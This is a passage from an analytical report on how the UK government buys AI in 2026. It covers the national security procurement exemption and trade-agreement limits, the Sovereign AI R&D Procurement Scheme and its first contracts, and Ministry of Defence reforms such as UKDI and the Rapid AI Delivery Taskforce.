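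The Cabinet Office is therefore the most likely successor as sector lead. But the government's fact sheet on the changes does not mention the role, and it assigns support for emerging sectors to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. When the note was issued in June, its contact address was a DSIT mailbox. No minister appears to have said publicly whom a department should now consult about an AI purchase.

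New ministers also replaced those who had promised to hold departments to account. The UK Government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists John Healey as Chancellor, in place of Reeves, and Louise Haigh as Minister for the Cabinet Office.

### Whether the note binds the NHS

PPN 025 binds central government departments, their executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies (national organisations that work at arm's length from ministers). It does not name any NHS body, but NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, is formally a non-departmental public body, so the note should cover it. If ministers merge NHS England into the health department as planned, the note will cover its purchases there.

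NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, are a separate kind of public body and are not covered by the note, even though the GPA schedule lists them as central government buyers. They may still consider the guidance, and the Cabinet Office encourages them to contact the sector lead about large or complex purchases. A trust can also decide for itself whether to use the exemption.

### The legal test

A buyer who wants to keep out foreign suppliers usually has to pass two tests, one in the Act and one in the trade agreements.

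The Act exempts no sector automatically, so the buyer must decide for each contract whether the interests of national security justify setting the rules aside. The *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* mentions public order, economic security, foreign relations and the environment among those interests, and includes harm that builds up slowly as well as sudden crises. Only national security interests count, and a buyer "cannot use the exemption to secure economic benefits for itself".

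Economic security can be hard to distinguish from economic advantage, but the finance examples in the UK Government's *Guidance on Exempted Contracts* (2025) help. They include work at sites with confidential information about banknotes, and professional advice on the possible failure of a bank. News of that advice could start a panic, which is a security reason not to advertise the contract, whereas wanting to give a British bank more business would not be.

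The buyer cannot exempt an ordinary purchase by adding a small secret element to it. Under paragraph 7 of Schedule 2, the exemption does not apply if the buyer considers that the main part of the contract could reasonably go into a separate contract that would not be exempt. In judging this, the buyer may take into account the cost and trouble of splitting the work.

Officials should take legal advice throughout and write down their reasons when they make the decision. They must also decide whether to set aside the whole Act or only some of its rules, such as those on publication. The Cabinet Office describes the justification as a "sliding scale of risk" and warns that there is rarely a yes or no answer.

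A buyer that passes the Act's test is exempt from the rules on covered procurement but must still comply with section 90. To prefer a British firm over an American one in a purchase that a trade agreement covers, the buyer also needs an exception in that agreement. If an exception applies, the American firm has no treaty right to equal treatment in that purchase, so section 90 presumably no longer protects it. The guidance is a little inconsistent on this point, because the last step of its checklist gives non-discrimination as an example of a rule that a buyer might set aside. Even if the Act allowed that, Britain would still be bound by its treaty obligations.

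Most of the UK's agreements contain a security exception similar to Article III.1 of the *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (GPA). That article lets a member take any action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in purchases of arms, ammunition or war materials, purchases "indispensable for national security" and purchases for national defence.

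For a civilian AI contract, this leaves a buyer with three things to show:

- The buyer must identify an essential security interest. The Cabinet Office says this generally means a "quintessential" function of the state, such as protecting the population against external threats or keeping public order.
- The action must be necessary to protect that interest, which is likely only if the buyer has considered measures that restrict trade less and found them inadequate.
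- The purchase must be indispensable for national security. It isn't enough for it to be useful or important.

The words "it considers" appear to leave much of the judgement to the government concerned, but the Cabinet Office does not rely on them and tells officials that the action must actually be necessary. This cautious reading is probably the sensible one for an official who may have to defend the decision later.

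Security has a much narrower meaning in the treaty than in the Act. A slow loss of domestic AI capability could count as a national security concern under the Act without threatening a core function of the state, so a contract can qualify for exemption under the Act but not for an exception under the treaty. In its 2025 guidance, the UK Government said a contract that qualified under the Act was likely to qualify under the treaty too, but told buyers to check each case. That assumption was reasonable for work on banknotes but is much weaker for software in a tax office.

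A separate exception, Article III.2, allows measures necessary to protect public order or safety, or human life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The 2025 guidance explicitly rules out using it to favour UK suppliers or UK-made products in an arbitrary or unjustified way. Its example of a threat to public order is large-scale disorder "such as arson and looting", which suggests how serious the need should be.

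### An £8 million contract for health records

Suppose the Department of Health and Social Care wants an AI system that reads hospital records and finds patients who have missed follow-up treatment. It expects to pay £8 million over four years. A firm in Bristol, an American company and a German company are interested, and the minister would like the Bristol firm to win.

The note covers the purchase because the contract is worth more than £5 million and involves health records. The department has to consult the sector lead, but the contract is not exempt yet.

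Officials then write down three reasons for using the exemption: a hostile state might steal the records of millions of people, a foreign supplier or its government might cut off the service, and the contract would help the British AI industry. They have to remove the third because it is not a security interest. The other two might satisfy the Act if officials have evidence that the risks are real.

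The trade agreements are a bigger obstacle. The GPA covers computer services bought by the health department, so the American and German companies would normally have a right to equal treatment. Under Article III.1, protecting the population's records from a hostile state could count as an essential security interest. But it would be hard to argue that a tool for finding missed appointments is indispensable for national security.

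The department would also find it hard to argue that excluding foreign companies is necessary. It could require every bidder to keep the records in Britain, encrypt them, use vetted staff and accept inspections. In case the service is cut off, it could insist on a copy of the software that it can run itself, or pay for a fallback system. These conditions would probably protect patients better than a rule about nationality, because the Bristol firm might run its product on an American model in an American company's data centre.

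Article III.2 covers human health, but it doesn't justify the plan, because the German company could ask how excluding it would protect anyone's health if it met the same conditions as the Bristol firm. The department should therefore hold an ordinary competition with strict security conditions, even though the Bristol firm might lose.

If the system also handled the records of intelligence officers or monitored for signs of a biological attack, the purchase might be indispensable for national security, and even its requirements might be secret. The department could then set aside the rules on publication and invite a few security-cleared suppliers, including some from allied countries. To restrict the competition to British firms, it would still have to explain why a cleared company from an ally was too great a risk.

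### What ministers said and what the guidance allows

Ministers presented the policy mainly as help for British business. In March Ward told steelmakers, shipbuilders and "a small tech firm in the Midlands" that the government was on their side. In June Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the prime minister, promised to "back British businesses and jobs", according to the UK government's announcement of the guidance. Ministers' formal statements included the national security condition, but a business owner could easily have concluded that the government would now buy British in all four sectors.

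The guidance gives officials much less freedom than that. It mentions restricting a purchase to UK-based suppliers only once, in a table of steps, and allows it only "where justified" and consistent with the buyer's other duties. The same table suggests that officials who want to support jobs and industry could use social value criteria instead of the exemption. The guidance also says that suppliers from close trading partners are expected to remain important.

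Fairbrother's letter to accounting officers is closer to the ministers' language. He wants them to consider how a purchase contributes to growth, jobs and skills in the UK when they judge value for money. This doesn't contradict the guidance, because value for money and the exemption are separate questions. But an official who read both documents could easily list British jobs among the reasons for using the exemption, and a losing bidder could use that record in a legal challenge.

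### The argument from dependence on foreign suppliers

The case for using the exemption more often is that when each department buys the best product for its own needs, the state can become dangerously reliant on a few foreign suppliers over some years, without anyone deciding that it should. Departments have little reason to prevent this, because if supplies were cut off, the harm would be spread across the whole country. The Cabinet Office therefore tells them not to decide solely on their "immediate operational priorities". It wants them to use their purchases to build a more diverse group of suppliers, which it calls "market shaping".

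A House of Commons committee also warned, in a report on technology sovereignty, that Britain could not assume its allies would always provide access to critical technologies such as AI. According to *Labour warned UK at risk of foreign tech giants 'pulling the plug'* (Koopman, 2026), the government replied in September 2026 that concentrated markets were a risk and that Britain had to reduce its "over-dependence". The government planned to use more suppliers, build more capability at home and work with trusted allies, without trying to make Britain self-sufficient.

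Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, told Koopman that Labour had "no plan" for what would happen if foreign states or companies cut off technology that public services rely on. Her criticism had some merit, because the government's reply was about reducing dependence over several years and didn't explain how services would keep running if access stopped suddenly. That would take fallback systems and contracts that let the state keep using the software, and departments can ask for both under the ordinary rules.

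The exemption is also poorly suited to preventing gradual dependence. A buyer has to justify it for each contract separately, but the danger comes from hundreds of contracts together. Each one may be inessential to national security even if the overall dependence is alarming.

The argument works better for hardware, since a country that controls its own data centres is harder to cut off. But Britain may also have the fewest companies to choose from in hardware. According to the *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025*, the UK is strong in chip design and photonics (the use of light to carry or process information), but a few global suppliers dominate advanced hardware. A department that wanted a large supply of AI chips might find no British firm able to bid.

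### The lawyers' warnings and the lack of known cases

Law firms have advised their clients not to read too much into the note. DWF's *National security meets procurement* (2026) says a buyer's reasons for using the exemption "cannot include protecting the economic interests of UK companies". The government's own example concerns only economic benefits for the buyer, but DWF's conclusion follows from the rule that security interests alone count.

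Osborne Clarke's *Regulated procurement* (2026) says the Cabinet Office has redrawn the exemption to cover the four sectors. Bevan Brittan (2026) more accurately points out that the note adds no new exemption to the Act. Osborne Clarke is right, though, that buyers have wide discretion over how and to whom they award exempt contracts, which the firm sees as a risk for suppliers based abroad. Bevan Brittan advises suppliers to check whether a buyer has interpreted the exemption too broadly, and to consider a challenge if so.

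Such a challenge would be difficult to bring. A supplier can enforce section 90 in the civil courts under the Act only if the contract is a covered procurement, so a foreign company would have to persuade the court that the exemption did not apply before it could sue for discrimination. It might also not learn about the contract in time, because the buyer may not have published anything.

When it launched the guidance, the government had already answered the fear of overuse by saying that the policy was consistent with trade agreements and that "trusted international partners" were at the heart of its procurement strategy. It was more worried that departments would use the exemption too little. PPN 025 mentions their uncertainty about when they may legitimately consider it, and the guidance warns that failing to use it where the evidence is clear could expose the government to avoidable risks.

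So far there is more sign of caution than of abuse. As of early December 2026, no department appears to have announced awarding an AI contract under the exemption. The government's June announcement listed several recent deals with British firms, including AI tools to help HMRC, the tax authority, find errors faster, but it did not link any of them to the exemption. A department could have used the exemption without announcing it, because exempt contracts need no award notice. Contracts above £5 million also take a long time to prepare, so a department that began planning one in June may not have signed it yet.

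## The Sovereign AI procurement scheme

The national security exemption leaves departments little room to reserve ordinary AI contracts for British companies. The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, however, explicitly limits applications to companies registered in the UK. This restriction is probably lawful because the scheme pays for research and development rather than finished products.

The scheme grew twice in 2026. Sovereign AI asked companies for their views in the spring, and Stotles' *Request for Information*, a copy of the notice on a tender-tracking site, gives a total of £80 million and contracts of up to £5 million. When John Healey, the Chancellor, launched the scheme on 31 August at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina, it had up to £100 million, with contracts of up to £10 million. Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, the scheme's web page, still gave £100 million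 in September, but the total was £180 million when ministers announced the first winners on 2 December. They do not appear to have explained the increase. The £180 million is the most the scheme can spend over its whole life, and British public bodies spend about the same amount on procurement every four hours.

### The four challenges

A company has to answer a challenge, which is a problem that a public body wants solved. The scheme opened with four.

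| Challenge | Partner | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NHS productivity | Department of Health and Social Care | Systems that automate work, coordinate care or support decisions |
| AI in defence missions | MoD | Open, modular AI that connects data and works in the field |
| Compute efficiency | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab | Hardware or software that gets more out of public AI computers |
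| Safe AI agents | National Cyber Security Centre | Ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents |

ARIA is a state agency that funds ambitious research, and AI agents are programs that carry out a series of tasks with some independence.

Some briefs are much more specific than others. For the agent challenge, Sovereign AI's *Procurement* asks for a method, ideally automated, that an organisation's head of information security could use to judge a particular agent in a particular setting. Sovereign AI prefers work that others can build on, such as tools based on open-source software. The defence brief identifies a gap in "edge" AI, which runs on equipment close to the soldier and must keep working without a connection to a distant data centre.

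The NHS brief, by contrast, would cover almost any software a hospital might use. Suppliers could propose ideas that officials had not thought of, but their bids would be hard to compare. Assessors might have to choose between a tool that plans nurses' shifts and one that speeds up discharge letters, which save different people's time in different ways.

### How a company applies

Applicants must be start-ups or SMEs that are registered in the UK and develop AI there. Registration and place of work are two ways to define a British firm. Ownership is another, but the scheme's web page does not mention it, so a small UK-registered company with American investors and engineers in Cambridge could presumably apply.

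*UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026) summarises the official competition guidance. A company first joins a list of approved suppliers and then submits a full proposal. The Sovereign AI team, the partner department and independent technical experts assess the proposal against published criteria. The deadlines are 1 October 2026, 1 December 2026 and 1 February 2027.

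Applicants do not have to pass the usual financial tests or say how long they have been trading. A company that wants money upfront must justify the request. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and Sovereign AI expects most to be worth £1 million to £3 million. At £2 million each, the full £180 million would pay for 90 contracts.

The guidance also requires at least half of a contract's value to go directly on R&D services. The technology must be between levels four and eight on the technology readiness scale, a nine-point measure of how close an invention is to routine use. At level four the main parts work together in a laboratory, and at level eight the complete system has passed its tests. The minimum of four excludes the earliest ideas, although the MoD's brief advertises a high tolerance for technology low on the scale.

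The company keeps the intellectual property it creates and can sell the product to other customers. The government receives a licence to use the outputs, data and results for public-sector purposes. In the spring notice that Stotles copied, Sovereign AI gave two reasons for wanting such rights, "adherence to procurement law" and the retention of knowledge. It did not explain the legal reason, but a contract that gave the state nothing in return would look a lot like a subsidy.

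The process has been fast so far. The first two winners almost certainly applied by the first deadline, 1 October, because the second was only a day before ministers named them. If so, they got a result about two months after the first deadline and three months after the launch.

Without financial tests, much depends on the assessors. Business Quarter's *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive* (2026) argues that a scheme for newer businesses needs strong technical assessment but must avoid "rebuilding the same barriers" in another form. A young company could take an upfront payment and collapse halfway through the project, but that risk seems acceptable for contracts of this size. Some research is bound to fail, and if every project succeeded, the scheme would probably be supporting firms that did not need the help.

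### Why research leaves room to favour British firms

Even the smallest contract in the scheme is well above the £135,018 threshold for government departments, so Sovereign AI needs a lawful way to avoid the Act's full rules. Neither the launch announcement nor the scheme's web page names one. The most likely one is paragraph 22 of Schedule 2 to the Act, which exempts contracts for R&D services.

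According to the UK Government's guidance on exempted contracts, the research must be for the public benefit and the contract must not include goods or building works. The services may consist of any of these activities:

- fundamental research, with no particular use in view
- applied research towards a specific objective
- experimental development, which creates a new product or service or substantially improves an existing one
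- making and testing prototypes.

The exemption does not cover commercial production, including the tools or industrial processes needed to manufacture the result. That limit is fairly clear for a drone, because mass-producing it requires a factory line, but much less clear for software, because the program that passes its trial in one hospital may be nearly identical to the one that later runs in fifty.

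The scheme's terms fit this exemption well. Sovereign AI describes the work as "pre-commercial R&D", and in its spring notice it asked for a demonstrator that proves a concept, "not a final commercial solution". The rule that half the value must go on R&D services is also consistent with the exemption.

DSIT used the exemption in the summer for a similar purchase, a set of up to eight contracts to develop AI tutors for schools. The notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, cites paragraph 22 as the reason the Act's rules do not apply. The contracts "do not include the provision of AI Tutoring Tools", which public bodies would have to buy separately. DSIT still held a competition, with one stage to select participants and two to score them.

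The scheme could also rely on the Act's grounds for awarding prototype contracts directly, without a competition. The UK Government describes these grounds as wider than the research exemption, but they would be an odd choice for a scheme that invites a whole industry to compete.

Research also has an advantage over national security as a reason to favour British firms, because the trade agreements matter much less for research contracts. Britain's list of services opened under the GPA does not appear to include R&D. If no other agreement covers the work either, section 90 does not protect foreign bidders, so Sovereign AI, unlike an NHS trust buying finished software, can ask for UK registration.

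This difference makes some sense. Governments can already give domestic companies grants to develop products, and paying for the same work under a contract does not disadvantage foreign companies much more, provided foreign companies can compete when the state buys the resulting product.

However, the exemption depends on what a contract is for, not on whether its title includes the word "research". Up to half of each contract's value may go on something other than R&D services, but the exemption would not apply if this included a delivery of computer equipment. The compute challenge comes close to including such a delivery, because it invites companies to trial and deploy "novel hardware". A company could build a new type of chip and test it as a prototype, but supplying racks of the chips for researchers to use every day would be an ordinary sale of goods.

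### The first two contracts

The Cabinet Office announced awards to Arondite and Doubleword on 2 December. Both companies will do all of their development work in the UK.

Arondite, founded by the former army officer Will Blyth and the engineer Rob Underhill, won £3.1 million for a project called Sovereign Harness. The project will add two AI capabilities to Cobalt, the company's software for coordinating missions, as part of the MoD's Taskforce RAID. The aim is to let the armed forces switch between suppliers' AI models without replacing the underlying systems.

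This addresses the fear of foreign suppliers cutting off access more directly than a rule about nationality would. If an American company withdrew its model, the MoD could switch to another. But this approach would make the MoD more dependent on Arondite, whose software would connect the models to everything else. The MoD presumably asked for open and modular designs partly to limit that dependence.

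Neither the Cabinet Office nor Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, reports a numerical target for Arondite. One sensible measure would be the time and cost of changing a model in a system troops already use.

The Royal Navy, the army's 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use Arondite's Cobalt, and the company had recently won a separate Royal Navy contract worth several million pounds. It tripled its staff to 80 in 2026. The award may still be good value for the MoD, but it provides little evidence of whether the scheme can help a firm that has never had a public-sector customer.

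Doubleword, founded in 2021 by researchers from University College London and Oxford, won £2 million for an 18-month project. The project will give the government access to AI models running on computers in Britain. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, and may come from anywhere, so "sovereign" here describes the infrastructure. Doubleword calls the project His Majesty's Token Service, after the tokens, or fragments of text, that language models process. Wraight reports that the company will test it first on the AI Research Resource, the state's network of AI supercomputers, which includes Isambard-AI.

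The project aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, but the announcement does not give the baseline. Earlier in 2026, Doubleword had already tripled the efficiency of such work on Isambard-AI using software alone, which, all else being equal, cuts the cost of each unit by two-thirds. If officials measured the 50% cut from before that improvement, the company would have met the target before the project started. Doubleword presumably has to halve the cost again, but the government should publish the baseline.

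The project will also use real government work to compare the performance, cost, speed and energy use of open models with those of closed models that companies host overseas. The results could help departments that never buy anything from Doubleword, so this part is easy to defend as research for the public benefit. Providing models for 18 months looks more like an ordinary computer service. If the scheme relies on the research exemption, the government would have to argue that officials' use of the models is part of the experiment.

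The two awards come to £5.1 million, less than 3% of the scheme's total. Almost nine months after Livermore chose defence and health for his pilot, the scheme had a winner in defence but had made no award for the NHS challenge or the challenge on AI agents. Ministers do not appear to have said why. The assessors may still be considering applications, or they may have found none good enough. The next round opens on 7 December and is presumably the one that closes on 1 February 2027.

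### From demonstrator to purchase

A successful company finishes the project with a demonstrator, test results and the rights to its invention. Salvador notes that winning would not guarantee that the government deploys the technology. Business Quarter thinks the scheme's broader test is whether it leads to lasting contracts or "isolated pilot projects".

The government could have linked the research to a purchase. According to government guidance, a buyer can include a research phase in a competitive flexible procedure, a competition whose stages the buyer designs, and then buy the resulting product. Transport for London ran a similar contest that combined research and purchase. But if a contest leads to the purchase of a civilian product, American and European companies usually have a right to take part. Outside defence, ministers can therefore rarely reserve the research for British firms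 and also offer the winner a sale. The Sovereign AI scheme reserves the research for British firms but does not guarantee that the government will buy the result.

A department or hospital that wants the finished product will usually have to run a new competition. The company that built the demonstrator should have an advantage, because it knows the users and has evidence from a real setting. It can still lose to a larger company that watched the trial, copied the idea and offered a lower price. British taxpayers would then have paid to prove there was a market for another company's product. The public might still get a better service for less money, but that is not what ministers promised British founders.

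The company can also join a framework and take orders through it. Business Quarter gives the example of G-Cloud 15, a framework for cloud services worth about £14 billion. It lets new suppliers join at intervals during its four-year term, so start-ups avoid the long wait that shuts them out of older frameworks. The framework could suit a service like Doubleword's, which many departments might want in much the same form. But joining doesn't guarantee orders, and foreign suppliers can join too.

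The licence gives the government a third option: to use the results without buying again. This probably has limited value for most products. In the spring notice, the government's rights covered only what a company created during the project, and the company kept everything it had before. A department might therefore have the right to use a new feature but not the software that the feature needs to run. It would also have to pay someone to host the system, fix faults and answer users' calls.

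The route from research to purchase is easiest in defence, where the MoD can often prefer a British supplier at both stages. The forces also already use Arondite's platform, so a successful trial would improve something they have bought. An NHS winner would have to sell to many separate hospital trusts, each with its own budget and assessments, and would usually compete with foreign companies for their contracts.

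To address part of this problem, the government's AI plan of January 2025 recommended a "scaling service" that would give successful pilots senior support and central funding, so that other public bodies could adopt them. The launch announcement for the Sovereign AI scheme mentions a "credible route to wider adoption" but includes no money for it. Without a budget for adoption, a product may succeed in a pilot and still be one that no public body can afford.

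### The case for an early customer and the objection

Supporters can argue that the scheme is worth having even if few demonstrators lead to public contracts, because winners can show their results to other customers. The spring notice also mentioned private investors, who may hesitate to fund a product until someone has shown that it works. A department's test can be more convincing than the company's own, because the department has real records, real users and no stake in the company's success. Economists have studied older schemes based on the same argument.

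Officials who have tried three ways of automating hospital referrals should also write a better requirement when they eventually buy a system, whoever wins the contract. The benefit is largest when the results are widely available. DSIT plans to publish the quality standard and research findings from its tutoring programme so that companies outside the programme can use them, while each supplier keeps the rights to its own prototype. The Sovereign AI scheme's launch announcement and web page contain no similar commitment.

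The main objection comes from Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a commentary by a procurement law scholar on the January 2025 plan. It predates the scheme, but it describes a danger in the way the scheme works. His argument has three steps:

1. The Act lets a public body award a contract for a prototype without competition, even if the body does not end up owning the result.
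2. Official guidance on intellectual property prefers to leave new rights with the supplier when no one can easily separate them from what the supplier already owned, as is common with software that runs on the supplier's own servers.
3. The supplier's exclusive rights can then justify another direct award, this time for a much larger contract to use the product widely.

A company could go from an idea to a national contract in this way without competing. Sanchez-Graells calls this a "potential loophole in competitive procurement of AI solutions". He suggests the state might normally keep the intellectual property in AI prototypes, and he wants more thought about whether some of these contracts should be grants.

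Companies compete for contracts under the Sovereign AI scheme, and independent experts help judge them, so the first step does not describe the scheme very well. However, foreign companies without a UK-registered business cannot enter. He also wanted a single standard procedure for buying AI, because start-ups waste time learning new rules for each competition. The scheme comes fairly close, with one application process for all its challenges.

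Winners keep their rights, and a department with a successful demonstrator will be tempted to buy it directly, especially while ministers are asking why more contracts do not go to British firms. The Act allows a direct award on the basis of exclusive rights only if no other supplier can provide what the buyer needs and there are no reasonable alternatives. A hospital could rarely make that case honestly for scheduling software, because many companies sell it. The MoD might find it easier to justify a direct award for an addition to Cobalt, because only Arondite fully controls the platform.

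State ownership of the rights would close the loophole, but it would also remove one of the scheme's main attractions, because investors are unlikely to fund a start-up that has given its best product to the government. A broader licence would be a better compromise. If the government could let other companies maintain and adapt the software, the original supplier would find it harder to claim that only it could do the work, and it could still sell the product elsewhere.

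As of early December 2026, no department appears to have bought a product from the scheme. Doubleword's project runs until about mid-2028, so the government has time to decide how it would buy one.

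## The Ministry of Defence: faster routes for AI suppliers

The MoD can favour British suppliers much more freely than a hospital, because trade agreements don't cover most military purchases. It also has more to spend on AI than the Sovereign AI scheme does. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) budgets £380 million for AI and autonomous systems in 2026-27, rising to £1.3 billion in 2029-30. The main difficulty for young firms has been how long the ministry takes to sign contracts.

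### Why the ministry has been slow

Most military purchases go through the National Armaments Director Group, which dates from April 2025. According to the UK Defence Journal, it brings together the ministry's equipment, digital, science and commercial teams. Officials take purchases through a cycle called CADMID (concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal). The cycle suits a frigate, because a shipyard needs a settled design before it starts building. But CSIS points out that software and AI still go through the same cycle, and an AI company may release several new versions of its product before the assessment stage ends.

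Before the latest reforms, the ministry took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. A start-up with 18 months of cash can't wait that long, but the biggest suppliers can because they have income from other defence contracts. The top ten suppliers account for 39% of the procurement budget.

Buying AI also takes skills that the ministry lacks. A system that passes its tests can become less accurate within months as an enemy changes tactics, so it needs repeated testing. The ministry's standard contract conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents but are poorly suited to training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. CSIS cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry which found that AI expertise had limited influence on the ministry's buying decisions. Requiring officials to choose within three months won't give them that expertise.

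Labour's reforms are the second attempt in about two years to speed up defence procurement. A Conservative minister had set default targets of three years for digital programmes and five for platforms such as ships, according to a Commons debate that Streetguide reproduces.

### What the Act allows in defence

The Act's separate category of "defence and security contracts" covers weapons and secret equipment, as well as anything a defence buyer needs for the armed forces' operational capability, readiness, safety, security or logistics. Civilian technology can therefore qualify because of how the forces will use it. For example, route-planning software that a council would buy under an ordinary contract can fall into this category if the army needs it to move ammunition.

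The category gives the ministry a higher threshold and, usually, the right to disregard foreign suppliers. The ministry may also modify a defence contract to keep up with new technology, where another buyer might have to hold a new competition, and it has extra grounds for direct awards. A framework closed to newcomers can last eight years instead of four, which is convenient for officials but means that a start-up that missed the deadline may have to wait longer to join.

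None of these freedoms requires the MoD to buy British, and a buyer who wants to stay with an American supplier can use most of them too.

### Three speeds for three kinds of purchase

Since 1 April 2026 the MoD has divided its purchases into three groups, each with its own target time for signing a contract. Burges Salmon's *Segmentation shake up* sets out the groups and targets, and the UK Defence Journal gives the previous times for the two slower groups.

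| Kind of purchase | Earlier time to contract | Target | When a purchase begun in April 2026 is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, tanks, aircraft | 6 years | 2 years | April 2028 |
| Upgrades, sensors, communications | 3 years | 1 year | April 2027 |
| Software, AI, off-the-shelf drones | No comparable figure | 3 months | July 2026 |

Only the three-month target has come due, and the Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published an average time or a success rate for it. The ministry reports in the investment plan that teams have chosen at least one of its six "Commercial Pathways", which are simplified buying routes, for over 300 new procurements. That figure doesn't measure how long the procurements took. The ministry must report to Parliament on the plan every year, starting by July 2027, and could publish contracting times then.

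How much the ministry's three-month target helps suppliers will depend largely on when officials start counting. Suppose a company shows its software to an army unit in January 2027, officials agree a requirement and a budget a year later, and they sign a contract in April 2028. If officials count from the agreed requirement, the ministry has met its target even though the company has waited fifteen months.

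Project teams choose a pathway themselves. For digital products, they can also use Commercial X, a team of commercial officers. The Ministry of Defence says the team has simpler governance and "a different approach to risk". A small company still has to find an opportunity on the Defence Sourcing Portal, where the ministry advertises contracts, and bid for it. CSIS notes that one of the new pathways is specifically for SMEs.

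The ministry favours British firms in a smaller programme, although the three groups do not distinguish them from foreign ones. The investment plan offers accelerated contracts of "up to £100m / 4Y" to British tech firms that have done little or no business with the MoD. The wording does not make clear whether £100 million is the limit for each contract or for all of them together. The aim is to find defence "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars. Luke Pollard, the defence procurement minister, mentioned a Defence Unicorn Fund in May when an MP asked what the ministry had done for software and AI suppliers (Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2026).

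The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025 two pager* (2025) promises to increase spending with small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) by £2.5 billion by May 2028. The investment plan describes this as a 50% rise in direct spending, which implies a baseline of about £5 billion. The target covers all SMEs, so the ministry could meet it without buying more AI.

The 2025 strategy also promised a new offsets regime by early 2026 to make foreign suppliers bring jobs or investment to Britain. The GPA bans offsets in the purchases it covers, but the ministry can demand them in most military contracts. At the end of June 2026 the regime was still subject to consultation.

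### UK Defence Innovation

UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) is the Ministry of Defence's agency for developing new technology. The ministry says it opened in July 2025 with a ringfenced budget of at least £400 million a year. Ringfencing matters because innovation money is an easy place to find savings when other projects overrun, and the ministry says 47 of its 49 major projects were late or over budget when Labour took office. It planned to spend over £142 million in UKDI's first year on drones and anti-drone weapons, more than a third of the agency's budget.

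UKDI is part of the National Armaments Director Group, and a new director general for innovation manages both UKDI and the ministry's science laboratory. UKDI's Rapid Innovation Team buys commercial technology for the most urgent military problems.

A company applies to UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) through a themed competition or a permanent open call. The *UKDI Standard Terms and Conditions* are short and fairly simple. The company keeps the intellectual property it creates, and the ministry gets rights to use it. The company has to accept the terms without changes and provide a full breakdown of its costs.

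UKDI pays only for costs a company has already incurred, allows at most six interim payments, and holds back at least 20% of the price until the work is complete. On a £300,000 project, a start-up would wait until the end for at least £60,000. The Sovereign AI scheme, by contrast, will consider paying upfront.

UKDI also checks every researcher on a project before it awards a contract. This can take up to six weeks for people who are not UK nationals, and an AI company may well employ several. A company whose proposal passes may still get no money, because UKDI can judge a proposal fundable without having the budget for it. UKDI then spends up to 12 months looking for a sponsor elsewhere in government.

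Ministers describe UKDI as a way for British companies to grow, but under its terms "in most cases there are no nationality restrictions". It generally does not fund commercialising ideas, so a successful company, like the winners of the Sovereign AI scheme, still has to find a military buyer for the finished product.

### The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

Keir Starmer and John Healey, then Defence Secretary, launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID) at London Tech Week in June 2026. It reports directly to Sir Richard Knighton, who as Chief of the Defence Staff heads the armed forces that will use the technology. UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), by contrast, is part of the ministry's buying arm.

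RAID is working on four problems: analysing intelligence faster, understanding radio and other electromagnetic signals, planning operations, and controlling swarms of drones. It has £100 million over four years, or about £1 in every £3,000 of the £298 billion defence budget for the period. It works in sprints of six to nine months, so if the first began in June, it should finish between December 2026 and March 2027.

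The UK government said at the launch that RAID had "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", but did not list them. The exemptions presumably let the taskforce skip some of the ministry's business cases and approval boards, but they can't exempt it from the Act.

A small company can send RAID an idea through an online "Industry Front Door". According to the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, this is not a procurement process or a commitment to buy, and the taskforce may not be able to answer every enquiry. A company that wants a contract has to wait for an opportunity through the ministry's usual commercial channels. The Front Door might still help it reach officials before they write a requirement.

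The launch announcement included a promise to work with the British tech sector and listed Rowden, a UK-based engineering company, among the first partners, but it did not limit RAID to British suppliers. The closest thing to a written preference for British suppliers is in a letter to staff from Healey, Knighton and other leaders, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They wanted to buy AI in a way that avoids dependence on one vendor, with "particular emphasis on minimising friction for sovereign SMEs". In the same list of actions, they promised to work with the American government to help Britain get access to the most advanced US models.

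### The founders' doubts and the record since

Some of the companies that RAID was supposed to help were sceptical. Coulter (2026) interviewed founders and investors a week after the launch for *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* Craig Beddis, head of the simulation company Hadean, said the MoD could not match funding to users with a real need. He said it was "completely unsustainable" to rely on the "philanthropy" of small firms offering free trials. Hadean had sold to the American military, and Beddis said start-ups like his have to "follow the money to grow".

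Andy Bloxham of Foresight Group, an investment firm, thought RAID was a credible attempt to move at the speed of software. But he warned that it depends on an older buying system "never designed for that pace". If a contract takes years, he said, many promising companies will run out of money or look elsewhere.

Knighton had partly anticipated this criticism at the launch, when he said he was determined that RAID would not be "just another piece of window dressing". At the end of June the investment plan gave RAID its £100 million and set budgets for related programmes. This addressed some of Beddis's complaint about unclear funding, but the plan was about a year late. Naval Technology reports that it was first due in summer 2025. The ministry's answer to Bloxham is the three-month target, but it has not yet published the figures that would show whether the target works.

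In January 2026 Pollard told an MP that the ministry had awarded only two AI contracts since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2026). He added that many other contracts include some AI but are not classed as AI contracts. The number of contracts involving AI is therefore higher, but nobody outside the ministry can tell by how much.

British firms have made some progress. CSIS describes a £900 million framework for AI that helps the army make decisions in its ASGARD targeting programme. Half of the framework's 26 suppliers are UK SMEs, although a place on it does not guarantee an order.

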